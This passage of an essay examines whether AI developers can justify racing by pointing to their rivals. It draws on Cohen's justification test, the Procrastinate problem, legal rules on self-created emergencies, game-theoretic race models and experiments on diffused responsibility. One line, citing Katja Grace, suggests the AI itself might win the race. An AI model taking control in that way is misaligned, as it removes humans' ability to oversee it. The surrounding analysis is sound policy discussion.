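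Cohen's test is even less open to the charge of fallacy, because he assumes from the start that the premises are true. It also doesn't test for hypocrisy. A smoker who warns others that smoking is dangerous may be a hypocrite, but his smoking doesn't make cigarettes dangerous, so he has no special duty to explain why the warning is true. A developer that warns of a race while racing does have something to explain, even if it has never said anything inconsistent.

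The objection does limit what critics may conclude. They can't use the test to show that a rival is far behind, that the rival is harmless, or that slowing down would be safe. Those are factual questions, and a developer that fails the test may be right about all of them.

### The parents may still be right to pay

A failed test does not settle what the listener should do either. The parents should probably pay the kidnapper, and a government might be right to help a developer whose conduct it deplores. Cohen points out that penal policies also lack comprehensive justification, because the crimes they are meant to reduce are not justified. Few people would abolish the police for that reason.

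The blog post *Justice for We but Not for Me* (2009) argues that a general policy of paying ransoms may be prudent, but that this does not make the payments just or entitle the kidnapper to them. Similarly, a government that accepted the race argument could grant a developer's request without owing the developer anything. It could attach conditions and ask the developer to stop doing whatever was making the rival faster.

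Cohen thinks the listener may also refuse. The poor might reasonably vote for higher taxes, even if this left them somewhat worse off, because they don't want to go along with an unfair demand. The rich are people, so refusing them isn't silly in the way that refusing to walk round a mountain out of anger would be. This argument is more persuasive about taxes than about catastrophes. Someone might give up some income to keep their self-respect, but accepting a much larger chance of disaster for that reason would be reckless. If the developer's forecast is right, the public's best response may be to do what the developer asks while urgently looking for a way out.

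Governments often have such a way out, because they can do more than accept or refuse. Unlike the parents, who cannot make the kidnapper return the child, a government can make rules for every developer in its territory at once. If A and B are both under its authority, it does not have to treat either company's plans as fixed, and it can choose the option that both left out. It has much less power over a rival abroad.

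### One of many, and threatening nobody

A developer might say that its own contribution is too small to matter. Cohen compares a rich individual to a member of a large band of kidnappers. The kidnapper could truthfully say that the child would remain captive if he went home, but that doesn't justify his taking part. Although he may be less responsible than a lone kidnapper, he can't say the crime has nothing to do with him.

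The comparison doesn't quite fit AI developers. Members of a kidnapping gang all work to keep the same child captive, and adding another member makes nobody safer. A careful developer can at least offer the replaceability reply, which would answer the question the test raises if the facts supported it, whereas merely being one of many developers would not.

Developers can also say that, unlike the kidnapper, they are not threatening anybody. *Cohen on Justice and Equality reading group (1)*, a 2009 post from an online reading group, summarised the first-person tax argument as amounting to blackmail. Cohen did not rely on this charge in his 1991 lectures. He accepted that the rich may only be warning the poor, because they would work less at the higher rate whether or not saying so gave them any leverage. By the same definition, a kidnapper who likes children and would prefer to keep this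 one if nobody paid is only giving a warning too, but he still has to explain why he would keep the child. Likewise, a developer that would race even if nobody were listening threatens nobody, but people can still ask why it races.

Another criticism is that Cohen describes high pay too grimly. According to *Incentives, Offers, and Community* (2017), people may grant someone higher pay because they demand it, but higher pay can also be an offer. For example, a hospital can offer a surgeon more money to move to a remote town when the surgeon has demanded nothing. On this view, such offers support the ideal of society as a cooperative venture for mutual advantage.

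Some dealings between governments and developers are like this. A government worried about a reckless foreign laboratory could offer a careful company computing power to get ahead of it, even if the company never asked for any. If the company has done nothing to speed up the foreign laboratory, Cohen's question has little force against the company. If the laboratory is close behind because it copied the company's work, the government is helping the company guard against a danger that the company helped create. How much the company contributed to the danger still matters, even when the arrangement is called an offer.

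### Professor Procrastinate

The poor can take it as given that the rich will work less, and vote accordingly. Cohen says the rich can't do the same, because they "cannot treat their own choices as objective data". This sounds right about the kidnapper, but it is less obvious for people who know their own weaknesses and want to plan around them.

Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter gave a well-known example in *Oughts, options, and actualism* (1986). Somebody invites Professor Procrastinate to review a book. He is the best person for the job and has the time, so the best outcome would be for him to accept and write the review. If he declined, somebody else would write a less good one. The worst outcome would be for him to accept and write nothing, which is what he would do if he accepted, although nothing would prevent him from writing the review. Jackson and Pargetter ask whether he should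 accept.

Actualists say he should decline, because what matters is what he would actually do after accepting. Possibilists say he should accept, because accepting is part of the best course open to him, and it is his own fault if he doesn't follow it through. The two sides agree on all the facts but disagree about whether he may treat his own future misconduct as fixed when he decides what he ought to do now.

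Each view has implications that can look absurd. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) describes a murderer who could kill nobody today and nobody tomorrow. But if he kills nobody today, he will freely choose to kill ten people tomorrow, and if he kills one person today, he will kill no one else. Actualists seem committed to saying that he ought to kill one person today. Possibilists must tell Procrastinate to accept the review even if his failure to write it would lead to someone's death.

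Woodard presses the second problem in *What's wrong with possibilism*. Possibilists allow a person to take into account other people's likely failures, but not the person's own. If a colleague were going to write the review, everyone would agree that the colleague's laziness was a reason not to accept on his behalf. Woodard finds it very hard to believe that this laziness stops mattering just because it is one's own, especially when the stakes are high. He suggests that people with possibilist sympathies should take a more moderate view, on which both what someone would do and what they could do at their best can matter.

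In *Knowing Yourself*, Baker thinks each side refutes the other, because ordinary moral beliefs are inconsistent. In one of his examples, Sarah can save everyone in a power plant by holding down a lever, but a spider is on it. She is free to hold on, yet she knows she would let go and run, and everyone would die. If she sounds the alarm and leaves at once, half her co-workers will survive. Sounding the alarm seems wise, but Baker denies that she can justify letting half of them die by saying that she would otherwise have let them all die.

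Jackson and Pargetter were actualists, but in a passage quoted in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), they say both that Procrastinate ought to decline and that he ought to accept and then write the review. He can't do both, but he ought to decline only because he would write nothing if he accepted. If he did accept and write the review, that reason would disappear, so he can still do everything he ought to do.

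An AI developer could be in Procrastinate's position. Suppose developer A is considering an agreement with developer B to pause for a year. The best outcome is that A signs and complies. The second best is that A refuses and both continue in the open, where outsiders can see some of their work. The worst is that A signs and then breaks the agreement in secret, with fewer outside checks and little chance of another agreement afterwards. A knows that if it signed, it would give in to the temptation to break the agreement after a few months.

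An actualist would tell A not to sign, and A could then truthfully announce that a pause would not hold. An independent analyst who said this would be forecasting A's conduct, but A would also be admitting that it would break the agreement, and the public can ask why. Even a thorough actualist can ask this, because refusing to sign is A's best option only given that it would cheat. The same goes for a government that predicts its own failure to cut emissions. A can still treat B's conduct as a fact when B really is independent, since both actualists and possibilists allow people to plan around what others will do.

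Some philosophers take a middle position called securitism, which holds that what a person should do depends on which courses of action they can secure now. Procrastinate should accept if he could make a firm plan today that would get the review written, and otherwise decline. As an everyday example of such planning, Baker mentions that someone who often overeats shouldn't keep junk food in the house.

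Developer A has more ways to control what it will do later than Procrastinate does. It could let inspectors monitor its computing centres, or agree to penalties large enough to make cheating pointless. If such measures would make A keep the agreement, then A can ensure now that it will sign and comply, and its prediction that it would cheat is no longer a reason to refuse. A can't fairly cite its own unreliability as a reason to keep racing until it has looked for such measures.

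## How the law treats people who create the emergency they plead

Cohen thought the kidnapper had to answer for making his own premise true. Courts face a similar problem when people who have broken a rule plead an emergency they created. Judges have given very different answers about whether the excuse still holds.

### The knock on King's door

*Kentucky v. King*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 2011, began with a drug deal in Lexington, Kentucky. In October 2005 an undercover officer watched a suspected dealer sell crack cocaine outside an apartment complex and radioed uniformed officers to hurry before the dealer got indoors. They ran into a passageway with an apartment on each side just as a door shut. The undercover officer had radioed that the dealer was heading for the apartment on the right, but they had already left their cars and missed the message. They smelled marijuana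 smoke from the apartment on the left, so they banged on that door as loudly as they could and shouted that they were police.

One of them, Steven Cobb, testified that they heard people moving about and thought someone was going to destroy evidence. They announced that they were coming in, and Cobb kicked in the door. They found Hollis King, his girlfriend and a guest who was smoking marijuana. They also found more marijuana and some cocaine. The dealer was in the other apartment. King pleaded guilty but kept the right to appeal the search, and was sentenced to 11 years.

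The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and police normally need a warrant to enter a home. They can enter without one in an emergency, for instance to stop someone destroying evidence. Lower courts had added that police could not rely on an emergency they had created. The Kentucky Supreme Court ruled for King on that basis, finding that the officers should have foreseen that their knock would lead the occupants to destroy drugs.

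Eight of the nine federal justices disagreed. Justice Samuel Alito wrote for them that merely causing the emergency could not be enough to defeat the plea, because police nearly always cause this kind of emergency. People rarely flush valuable drugs down the toilet unless they think the police are coming. The lower courts had therefore looked for some further test. Alito rejected four of theirs, and a fifth that King proposed:

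| Police lose the plea if they ... | Why the justices rejected the test |
|---|---|
| created the emergency in bad faith, to avoid getting a warrant | Courts judge a search by the circumstances, not the officer's motive |
| could reasonably have foreseen the emergency | Officers who must decide quickly could not tell how predictable was too predictable |
| had enough evidence and time to get a warrant | Police may have good reasons to wait, such as wanting to ask for consent first |
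| departed from good police practice | The test is unclear, and police agencies should set their own practices |
| made a reasonable person think that entry was imminent and inevitable | Too much would depend on tone of voice and the force of the knock |

Alito illustrated the problem with a foreseeability test by imagining officers who had smelled nothing and knew only that the dealer was in one of 3, 5, 10 or 20 apartments. He asked whether officers who knocked on a random door to ask for help should have foreseen that the people inside would start destroying evidence.

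Under the rule Alito adopted, police may rely on an emergency unless they created it by violating the Fourth Amendment or threatening to do so. The officers had done neither before they went in. Anyone may knock on a door, and the people inside don't have to open it. Alito added that occupants who choose to destroy evidence instead "have only themselves to blame" for the search.

Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the only dissenter, thought the urgency had to exist when the police arrived, and not be "prompted by their own conduct". Nothing suggested that anyone in the apartment was worried about the police before the knock, and officers could have stood guard while a colleague went for a warrant. On her account, the police created all of the danger to the evidence by knocking. Under Alito's rule, this doesn't matter as long as the knock was lawful.

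Little remains of the older exception. NC Criminal Law's *Kentucky v. King and the Officer-Created Exigency Doctrine* (2011) points out that if police are already violating the Fourth Amendment when they create an emergency, courts can exclude the evidence for that reason alone. The Congressional Research Service's *Warrantless, Police-Triggered Exigent Searches* (2011) suggested that courts might instead demand more before accepting that an emergency existed.

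That is how King eventually won. Both courts had only assumed there was an emergency when they considered who had created it, and the justices sent the case back to Kentucky to decide whether there had been one. In *Hollis Deshaun King v. Commonwealth of Kentucky*, Schroder (2012) wrote for the state's highest court that Cobb had spoken repeatedly of "possible" destruction but had never said which sounds suggested it. The sounds he described were no different from ordinary household noise or people getting up to answer the door. The court vacated the conviction more than six years after the search because the police had never shown there was an emergency.

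### Necessity between states

International law is stricter with governments that break their obligations and plead necessity. The main rule is Article 25 of the articles on state responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, completed in 2001. A state can plead necessity only if breaking the obligation was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. The breach must not seriously damage an essential interest of the states owed the obligation, or of the international community. A state that meets these conditions still loses the plea if it contributed to the situation.

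The Commission applied a similar rule to *force majeure*, the plea that something beyond a state's control made it impossible to comply. Under Article 23, a state can't use that plea if the situation is due to its own conduct, "either alone or in combination with other factors".

In 1997 the International Court of Justice applied an earlier draft of Article 25 in the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros case. Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed in 1977 to build a system of dams and locks on the Danube. In 1989 Hungary suspended and then abandoned its share of the work. It later argued that the project would have endangered Budapest's drinking water and the plants and animals of the river plain.

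The judges readily accepted that Hungary had an essential interest in its environment. They held that even a distant peril can be imminent, but only if it is already certain and inevitable, and the damage Hungary feared was neither. Hungary could also have responded in other ways, such as dumping gravel in the river to protect the riverbed or treating the river water before people drank it. The judges said it made no difference that treatment would have cost more.

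The judges added that Hungary could not have relied on necessity even if it had proved the danger, because it "had helped, by act or omission to bring it about". Hungary had signed the treaty after many technical studies. In 1983 it asked to slow the work, mainly for economic reasons. In February 1989 it agreed to speed the work up, and three months later it began suspending it.

Hungary's suspension broke the treaty, but its earlier steps, signing the treaty and agreeing to build faster, were lawful. The judges still counted those steps against Hungary, whereas a lawful knock did not count against the police. The ruling is weaker authority on this point than it looks, because Hungary had already lost on other grounds and the judges did not say how much a state must contribute to an emergency before it loses the plea.

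A great deal of money depended on that question after Argentina's financial collapse in 2001. Argentina had attracted foreign investors to its gas industry by promising to calculate gas tariffs in dollars. In early 2002 it converted the tariffs to pesos, just as the peso was losing most of its value. Two American companies, CMS and LG&E, brought separate claims under the same investment treaty, and Argentina pleaded necessity in both cases.

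In 2005 the tribunal in the CMS case rejected the plea. It accepted that the crisis had foreign as well as domestic causes, but found that years of government policy had contributed substantially to it. It ordered Argentina to pay $133 million. In 2006 the LG&E tribunal excused Argentina for the worst of the crisis, from December 2001 to April 2003. It relied mainly on an emergency clause in the treaty and used Article 25 as support. It also held that the company had not proved that Argentina helped cause the crisis.

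The two tribunals considered the same crisis and the same government, and one arbitrator sat on both. Their decisions differed partly because of what the LG&E tribunal expected the investor to prove, but the question is also hard in itself. Governments nearly always contribute to their countries' economic crises, as police do to the destruction of evidence. If any contribution ruled out the plea, hardly any government could plead necessity in a financial crisis. If the contribution has to be substantial, somebody must estimate how bad the crisis would have been under better policies, and economists can disagree about that for decades.

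### Degrees of fault

Criminal law excuses people who do harm to prevent something worse, such as destroying a house to stop a fire from consuming a town. In *Causing the Conditions of One's Own Defense*, Robinson (1985) examined how American law treats people who caused the danger themselves. In his main example, a defective muffler on a camper van starts a forest fire, and the driver burns a field as a firebreak.

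Some states denied the defence to anyone who had contributed to the emergency, even blamelessly, so this driver could be guilty of arson. Others denied it only to people who were at fault, but did not distinguish between degrees of fault. A driver who had carelessly neglected the muffler would be as guilty of arson as one who had started the forest fire on purpose.

Under section 3.02(2) of the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 for states to adapt, people who recklessly or negligently bring about the emergency lose the defence only for offences that require no more than that degree of fault. Recklessness means knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk, while negligence means failing to notice a risk that one should have noticed. If the driver should have noticed the defective muffler but didn't, a court could convict for negligently burning the field,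 where such an offence exists, but not for an offence that requires intention.

Robinson found two gaps in this rule. It is unclear whether the driver has to be negligent about the muffler itself, the chance of a spark, the chance of a forest fire, or the chance of a fire that would threaten a town and make it necessary to burn the field. The section also covers only recklessness and negligence, so someone who starts the forest fire deliberately appears to keep the defence.

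Negligence law, which decides who pays for accidents, makes some allowance for emergencies. Under the sudden emergency doctrine, a driver who swerves when a child runs into the road need not choose as well as someone with time to think. Courts generally refuse this allowance to drivers whose own carelessness created the emergency, for example by speeding past a school. Even a driver who reacts perfectly once the child appears may be liable for the speeding that left no time to stop.

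### Separating the two acts

Robinson wanted to apply the same idea throughout criminal law. The driver would keep the defence for burning the field no matter how the forest fire began, and the law would deal separately with the conduct that started that fire.

His main reason is that society wants someone to burn the field to save the town. If the law denies the defence to the person who started the original fire, that person has less reason to do so. The owner of the field could also lawfully stop them, even if the owner cared more about the crop than about the townspeople. And if a neighbour helped burn the field, the neighbour would be acting lawfully but the person who started the original fire would not. Under his proposal, that person has an extra reason to stop the fire, because they may be liable for deaths in the town if it spreads.

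The seriousness of the earlier offence would depend on what the person intended or foresaw when committing it. Someone who starts a forest fire to get an excuse for burning an enemy's farm as a firebreak has intentionally destroyed the farm, and would be guilty even if somebody else lit the firebreak. Someone who only knew that the fire might make a firebreak necessary has destroyed the farm recklessly.

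Robinson would apply this even when the earlier act is lawful. In one example, a man writes to a violent acquaintance and falsely claims to have the acquaintance's stolen watch. He expects the acquaintance to attack him and plans to kill him in self-defence. Sending the letter is not a crime, but Robinson would hold the writer liable for murder, or at least attempted murder, because of the plan behind it. The U.S. Supreme Court, by contrast, refused to ask why police had knocked. The approaches differ partly because Robinson was deciding how much blame a person deserves, while Alito was writing a rule that officers could follow in a hurry.

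One precedent he cites is a 1936 Massachusetts case in which a sheriff forgot to write a man's name and the hearing time on a summons, then arrested him for failing to appear. The court held that the arrest was justified but that the sheriff was liable for the damage his careless paperwork had caused.

According to Christopher (2017), in *Exculpation as Inculpation*, most criminal theorists now favour something like this approach, which grants the defence but punishes the person for arranging to have it, while the law itself mostly just denies the defence. Christopher notes that the approach seems paradoxical. Alexander (2012), in *Causing the Conditions of One's Defense*, sees no theoretical problem, because a person can be culpable at one time and blameless later. Unlike Robinson, he also thinks the Model Penal Code comes close to getting this right.

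### What a racing developer could plead

These rules cover police searches, treaty breaches, crimes and accidents, not AI development, so they apply only by analogy to a developer that cuts safety checks because a rival is close. But they show which facts about a self-made emergency have seemed important to people deciding real cases.

| | Police searches | Article 25 | Model Penal Code 3.02(2) |
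|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier conduct was lawful | Police keep the plea | State can still lose the plea | Person can still lose part of the defence |
| Emergency was foreseeable | Irrelevant | Counted against Hungary | Helps to decide the degree of fault |
| Size of contribution | Irrelevant | Must be substantial, according to the CMS tribunal | No stated threshold |
| Other options existed | Irrelevant that police could have sought a warrant | State loses the plea | Defence fails if the harm was unnecessary |

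A developer would do best under the police rule, since training and releasing AI models is generally lawful. It could say that its rivals chose to race, much as Alito said that the occupants chose to destroy evidence. But the occupants themselves lost the protection of a warrant. When a developer shortens its safety tests, the public bears much of the added risk, even though it did nothing to speed up the race. The rules for states and careless drivers fit better, because they protect people who had no part in creating the emergency.

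A foreseeability test would count heavily against a developer. Alito rejected that test largely because officers decide in seconds, but developers plan their models over months and can study how competitors responded to the last one. A company that says a rival's progress forces it to hurry can foresee that its own progress will have the same effect on the rival.

The size of the contribution would be as hard to settle as it was for Argentina. In the earlier example of developers A and B, A's withdrawal delayed the dangerous capability by two months or 12. A tribunal might call two months incidental and 12 substantial, but it would first have to find out how much B depends on A. The LG&E tribunal left it to the investor to prove that Argentina had contributed. That would be a bad rule for developers. It would be fairer to ask A for the evidence, because A can often see who is trying to copy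 its models and outsiders usually can't.

Hungary's case suggests that a developer's plea would fail if the developer had another way to avert the danger, even an expensive one. It could tighten its security so that rivals have less to copy, delay a release while it finishes testing, or offer to stop if others do. But the alternative would have to work. If pausing alone would let a more reckless company take the lead, pausing would not avert the danger, and the plea would not fail on this point.

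A warrant also means someone other than the police officer decides whether a search is justified. The International Court of Justice likewise held that a state is not the sole judge of whether it meets the conditions for necessity. A developer that relaxes its rules because of its own forecast about a rival is judging its own plea. If outside experts could review the forecast in time, the developer has little reason not to let them.

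Robinson's approach would be more lenient toward a developer that is already in a race. Suppose A's published methods have helped a reckless rival get within weeks of a dangerous capability, and A can prevent a disaster only by skipping a month of tests. Skipping them might be justified, and guilt should not stop A from doing so. A would still be responsible for helping the rival, to the extent that it foresaw the result.

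His separation of the two acts works for the forest fire because burning a field does not start another forest fire. In a race, A's response to one emergency can help cause the next. For example, A might skip a month of tests to stay ahead of B, and B might then skip two months to catch up. A could plead necessity each time and be right about the immediate danger, even though each justified decision made the next one more likely.

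## Race models and experiments: how much one competitor adds

Suppose developer A skips a month of tests and developer B responds by skipping two. A may have started because it wants to be ahead whatever B does, or only because it fears that B will get ahead. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, treats these two cases as different games.

### Two games that can end in a race

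A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, has a simple model that can produce either game. Two developers each decide whether to pause or to build superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first. The winner's AI either does what its developer wants or causes a catastrophe that is equally bad for both developers.

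To put invented numbers on this, suppose that winning safely is worth 10 to a developer, that seeing the rival win safely is worth −10, that a catastrophe is worth −90, and that nobody building anything is worth 0. If the chance of a catastrophe is 5%, A can expect these payoffs (B's are the mirror image):

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 0 | −14 |
| A races | +5 | −4.5 |

The +5 combines a 95% chance of gaining 10 with a 5% chance of losing 90. A and B each do better by racing, whatever the other does. They are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma, in which both race and expect −4.5, although both would have been better off if both had paused.

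Now suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 20%:

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 0 | −26 |
| A races | −10 | −18 |

A now does better by pausing if B pauses, but still does better by racing if B races, since racing gives it an even chance of winning. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt. The developers can settle into both racing or both pausing, and each would prefer that both pause.

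In the prisoner's dilemma, A would race whatever it believed about B, so it can't honestly say that it is racing because B is. In the assurance game, A does better by racing only if it thinks the chance that B will race is above about 56%. If each developer believes this of the other, both will race and both will turn out to have been right. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn of this kind of self-fulfilling prophecy and argue that people who favour racing to AGI are treating the race as a prisoner's dilemma.

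Whether the developers face a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game depends on the stakes as well as the risk. If W is the value of winning and D is the harm of a catastrophe, they face an assurance game once the chance of a catastrophe passes W ÷ (W + D). In the example, this threshold is 10 ÷ 100, or 10%. If a catastrophe were 99 times as bad as winning is good, the threshold would be 1%. According to the post, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of doom at 10% or more. If they also think doom is more than nine times as bad as winning is good, they should prefer to stop, provided they could be sure that everyone else would.

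A reader of the post replied that some people may value winning much more than this because they hope superintelligent AI will save them from dying of old age. For someone who thinks winning is as good as doom is bad, the game changes only at 50%.

The harm of losing to a rival doesn't affect which game the developers are playing, but it does affect how sure each must be that the other will pause. At a 20% chance of catastrophe, A should pause if it is more than 44% sure that B will. If losing to B were worth −30 instead of −10, A would have to be 62% sure. At an 11% chance of catastrophe, just past the point where the game changes, A would have to be 90% sure even if losing were worth only −10. So a pause could be very hard to arrange even in an assurance game. The post's author thinks the hard part would be verifying that the other side had paused.

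Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make companies more likely to cooperate, each of which corresponds to something in this example: they trust one another, gain a lot when everyone cooperates (the 0), lose little when a rival doesn't reciprocate (the −26), gain little by taking advantage of a rival's restraint (the −10), and lose a lot when nobody cooperates (the −18).

Both tables also favour racing by putting the chance of a catastrophe at the same level whether one developer races or two. If B is racing anyway, A adds nothing to the danger by joining in. If instead each developer's AI had its own 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, even if it arrived second, the chance with two racers would be 36% (1 − 0.8 × 0.8), and A's payoff when both race would fall from −18 to −32.4. A would then do better to pause even if it were certain that B would race. Whether B's racing gives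 A a reason to race therefore depends on how much danger A would add.

### More firms, more risk

Real developers also choose how fast to race. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that must divide limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety lowers the risk of doom but delays the firm's arrival. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman had earlier argued in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) that the advantage of being first can make unsafe development attractive to each developer, even though it makes a disaster more likely.

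In the 2026 model, dividing the same total resources among more firms makes AGI arrive sooner and makes it more dangerous, because each firm spends a larger share on speed. One explanation is that a firm's safety work makes AGI safer only if that firm builds it first. The chance of that falls from one in two with two equal firms to one in ten with ten. As rivals multiply, a firm therefore has less reason to invest in safety work that will probably never be used.

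The model also has a critical market size, above which a firm that reaches AGI can expect to lose from doing so rather than gain. Firms race even above that size. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so the firm might as well race and hope to win.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Winning safely is again worth 10 and a catastrophe −90, but losing to a rival whose AGI is safe is now worth 0. The risk rises with the number of firms:

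| Number of firms | Chance of catastrophe | Expected value if the firm wins | Expected value if a rival wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6% | +4 | −5.4 |
| 4 | 9% | +1 | −8.1 |
| 6 | 11% | −1 | −9.9 |
| 8 | 12% | −2 | −10.8 |

If five firms mean a 10% risk of catastrophe, the critical size is five. With six, every firm would rather nobody built AGI than build it first. But winning is still worth 8.9 more than letting a rival win, compared with 9.4 with two firms. Going from two firms to six nearly doubles the danger but barely weakens the reason to race, because a catastrophe harms the loser as much as the winner.

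If one of the six firms dropped out, the risk would fall from 11% to 10%. That firm's expected payoff would get slightly worse, from about −8.4 to −9, because it would lose its one-in-six chance of winning. Each of the remaining five would improve from −8.4 to −7.2. The public, which has no chance of winning anything, would also be safer. A firm can truthfully say that quitting would hurt it and leave most of the danger in place. But its participation adds one percentage point of risk, which is a lot when the catastrophe could kill everyone.

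*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result with a separate model of when it is worth waiting before taking an irreversible step. It identifies a "suicide region" in which competitors rush to deploy a technology even though they expect it to do them more harm than good. In the model, greater catastrophic risk enlarges this region instead of deterring the race.

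In the Chicago model, giving every firm more resources always speeds up AGI, but the effect on safety reverses at the critical size. With few firms, extra resources can reduce the risk because firms spend some of them on safety. Limiting access to computing power could therefore increase the risk in a small market. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that firms may support regulation out of self-interest, because common rules relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety.

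One result counts against the claim that no developer can usefully slow down alone. If a firm can credibly commit to being more cautious, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may be better off. The firm would then reduce the danger by more than its own slowdown would alone. The result is about incentives, and the economists have not observed any AI company doing this. Rivals must also believe the commitment, and they are unlikely to believe a policy that the company can rewrite whenever it likes.

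### Racing without a reason to race

All these models predict what competitors will do from the payoffs. People who talk about the AI race often reason in the opposite direction. They see companies moving fast and conclude that moving fast must be in each company's interest.

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, objects to this inference in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026). She accepts that many people are building AI as fast as they can, but doubts that going fast is good even for them. She imagines chess champions playing fiercely at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. They are playing chess, but the event isn't a chess tournament in the sense that matters, and their strategy is a mistake.

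Her main image is of several cities, each hurrying to drag a wooden horse through its gates before its enemies bring in theirs. Each horse may contain treasure or hostile soldiers. If soldiers are likely enough, a city has no reason to pull in its horse just because other cities are pulling in theirs.

Grace thinks the mistake matters because people use the race to justify imposing large risks on others. They also use it to justify giving up on coordination, since they assume their rivals have an overwhelming incentive to keep going. A company that cites the race to defend its speed has to show that the incentives really favour racing, and it can't do that by pointing to its competitors' behaviour.

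In an earlier article for Time, she wrote that the incentives depend on, among other things, how much safety a slower pace adds, how much one developer's precautions protect everybody, how bad it is to come second, and how much the danger rises when another developer speeds up. She also pointed out that the winner of the race may be the AI itself.

Her argument doesn't show that the developers are wrong. If the chance of a catastrophe is only 5%, racing is the better choice in the first table. In an assurance game, a developer that expects its rivals to race is also right to race, even if everyone got into the race by mistake. The Trojan horse analogy fits best when another racer adds substantially to the danger, as in the example where the risk rose from 20% to 36%.

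### A race in the laboratory

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports an experiment in which people recruited online played rival technology companies in pairs. The analysis covered 338 participants in 172 pairs. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development without knowing what the other was choosing. Safe moved a company forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned 2 or 2.4 units per round, depending on the rival's choice, compared with 0.6 or 1 for Safe.

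The race had a 20% chance of ending after each round from the fifth onward, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player in front at the end won 100 units, or the two players shared the prize if they were level. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a maximum risk of 60%, a player who chose Unsafe in six rounds out of nine had a 40% chance of a setback.

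Under these rules, two players who always chose Safe for nine rounds would each earn 59 units. If both always chose Unsafe, each could expect about 61 units at the lowest level of risk, but only 27 at the middle level and 7 at the highest.

Fernández Domingos and Han had registered two main predictions in advance, and the results supported neither. People did not choose Unsafe significantly less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. Their attitudes to risk, measured by a separate task, did not predict their choices either.

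The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that a player was more likely to choose Unsafe if the rival had just done so. For a player who was level with the rival, had chosen Safe in the previous round and would otherwise have had an even chance of choosing Unsafe, the estimate implies that the chance rises to about 65% after the rival chooses Unsafe. Players who started with Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later.

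The finding in the paper's title is less secure. Players who were ahead seemed less likely to choose Unsafe after a round in which both had chosen Safe, but this was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). The researchers warn against reading the associations as causal, so "drives" in the title is too strong.

To explain the patterns, the researchers simulated players who follow simple strategies. One strategy starts with Safe and another with Unsafe, and both then copy the rival's last choice. When two players use the same one of these strategies, they repeat their opening move for the whole race. Two players who start with Unsafe therefore never choose Safe, though each could say in every later round that it was only responding to its rival.

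Every participant in the real experiment had a rival with the same incentives. There was no group without competition to compare them with, so the study can't show how much competition adds to risk-taking. Participants who chose Unsafe also risked only their own money if a setback occurred, whereas a developer that cuts safety tests mostly risks other people's safety.

### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

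Other experiments do involve harm to a third party. In 2013 Armin Falk and Nora Szech offered people €10 if they would let a healthy young mouse be gassed. As Discover's *Markets Make Us Less Moral* reported, 46% of the 124 people who decided alone accepted €10 or less. In a second group, a seller with a mouse and a buyer bargained over up to €20, and the mouse died if they agreed. In this group, 72% of sellers were willing to trade for €10 or less, and in a larger market with seven buyers and nine sellers, 76% were. A seller in the larger market could reason that a disappointed buyer would get a mouse from someone else.

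Many people took this as evidence that markets erode morals, but the people who decided alone chose once, while those in the markets had ten rounds. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, separated the two effects. Their participants could take up to 20 Swiss francs or have the experimenters donate 60 francs, enough to pay for an operation for a leprosy patient in India. The table gives the share willing to give up the donation for 10 francs or less:

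| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding outside a market | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Bargaining in a market | 41.8% | 74.5% |

The market made no significant difference, but repetition did. Part of the increase arose because both studies counted each person's least generous choice in ten rounds. When Bartling and colleagues used each person's median choice instead, the ten-round figures fell to about 57%, still well above those for one round. The 2013 experiment is therefore poor evidence that competition gives people an excuse to do harm.

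*Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2019) provides a better test. A person is pivotal if their own choice changes the outcome. 124 people each decided alone whether to take €10 and let one mouse die. Another 128 decided in groups of eight, with eight mice per group. Anyone in a group who took the money received €10, but if even one person took it, all eight mice died. 46.0% of those deciding alone took the money, compared with 58.6% of those in groups (p = 0.04). The less likely people thought they were to be pivotal, the more often they took it. The figures for people deciding alone match those in the 2013 experiment, so both studies probably used the same data for that condition.

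Every mouse in the groups died, compared with 46% of the mice whose fate depended on one person deciding alone. Most of that difference comes from the rule that a group's mice survived only if all eight people refused the money, and not from any change in morals. If people in groups had behaved as they did alone, all eight would have refused in fewer than 1% of groups (0.54⁸ ≈ 0.7%). When any one of several people can cause a harm, the harm may be nearly certain even though most of them are no worse than anyone else.

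The same researchers ran a second version with 481 people, who could take €10 or have €15 donated to a charity for children with cancer. Again, one selfish choice cancelled a group's donation. The share who took the money was 39.7% among those deciding alone and 58.3% in groups. No group made a donation. When the groups learned this and played again, the share rose by another 12.5 percentage points. Playing again barely changed the behaviour of people deciding alone.

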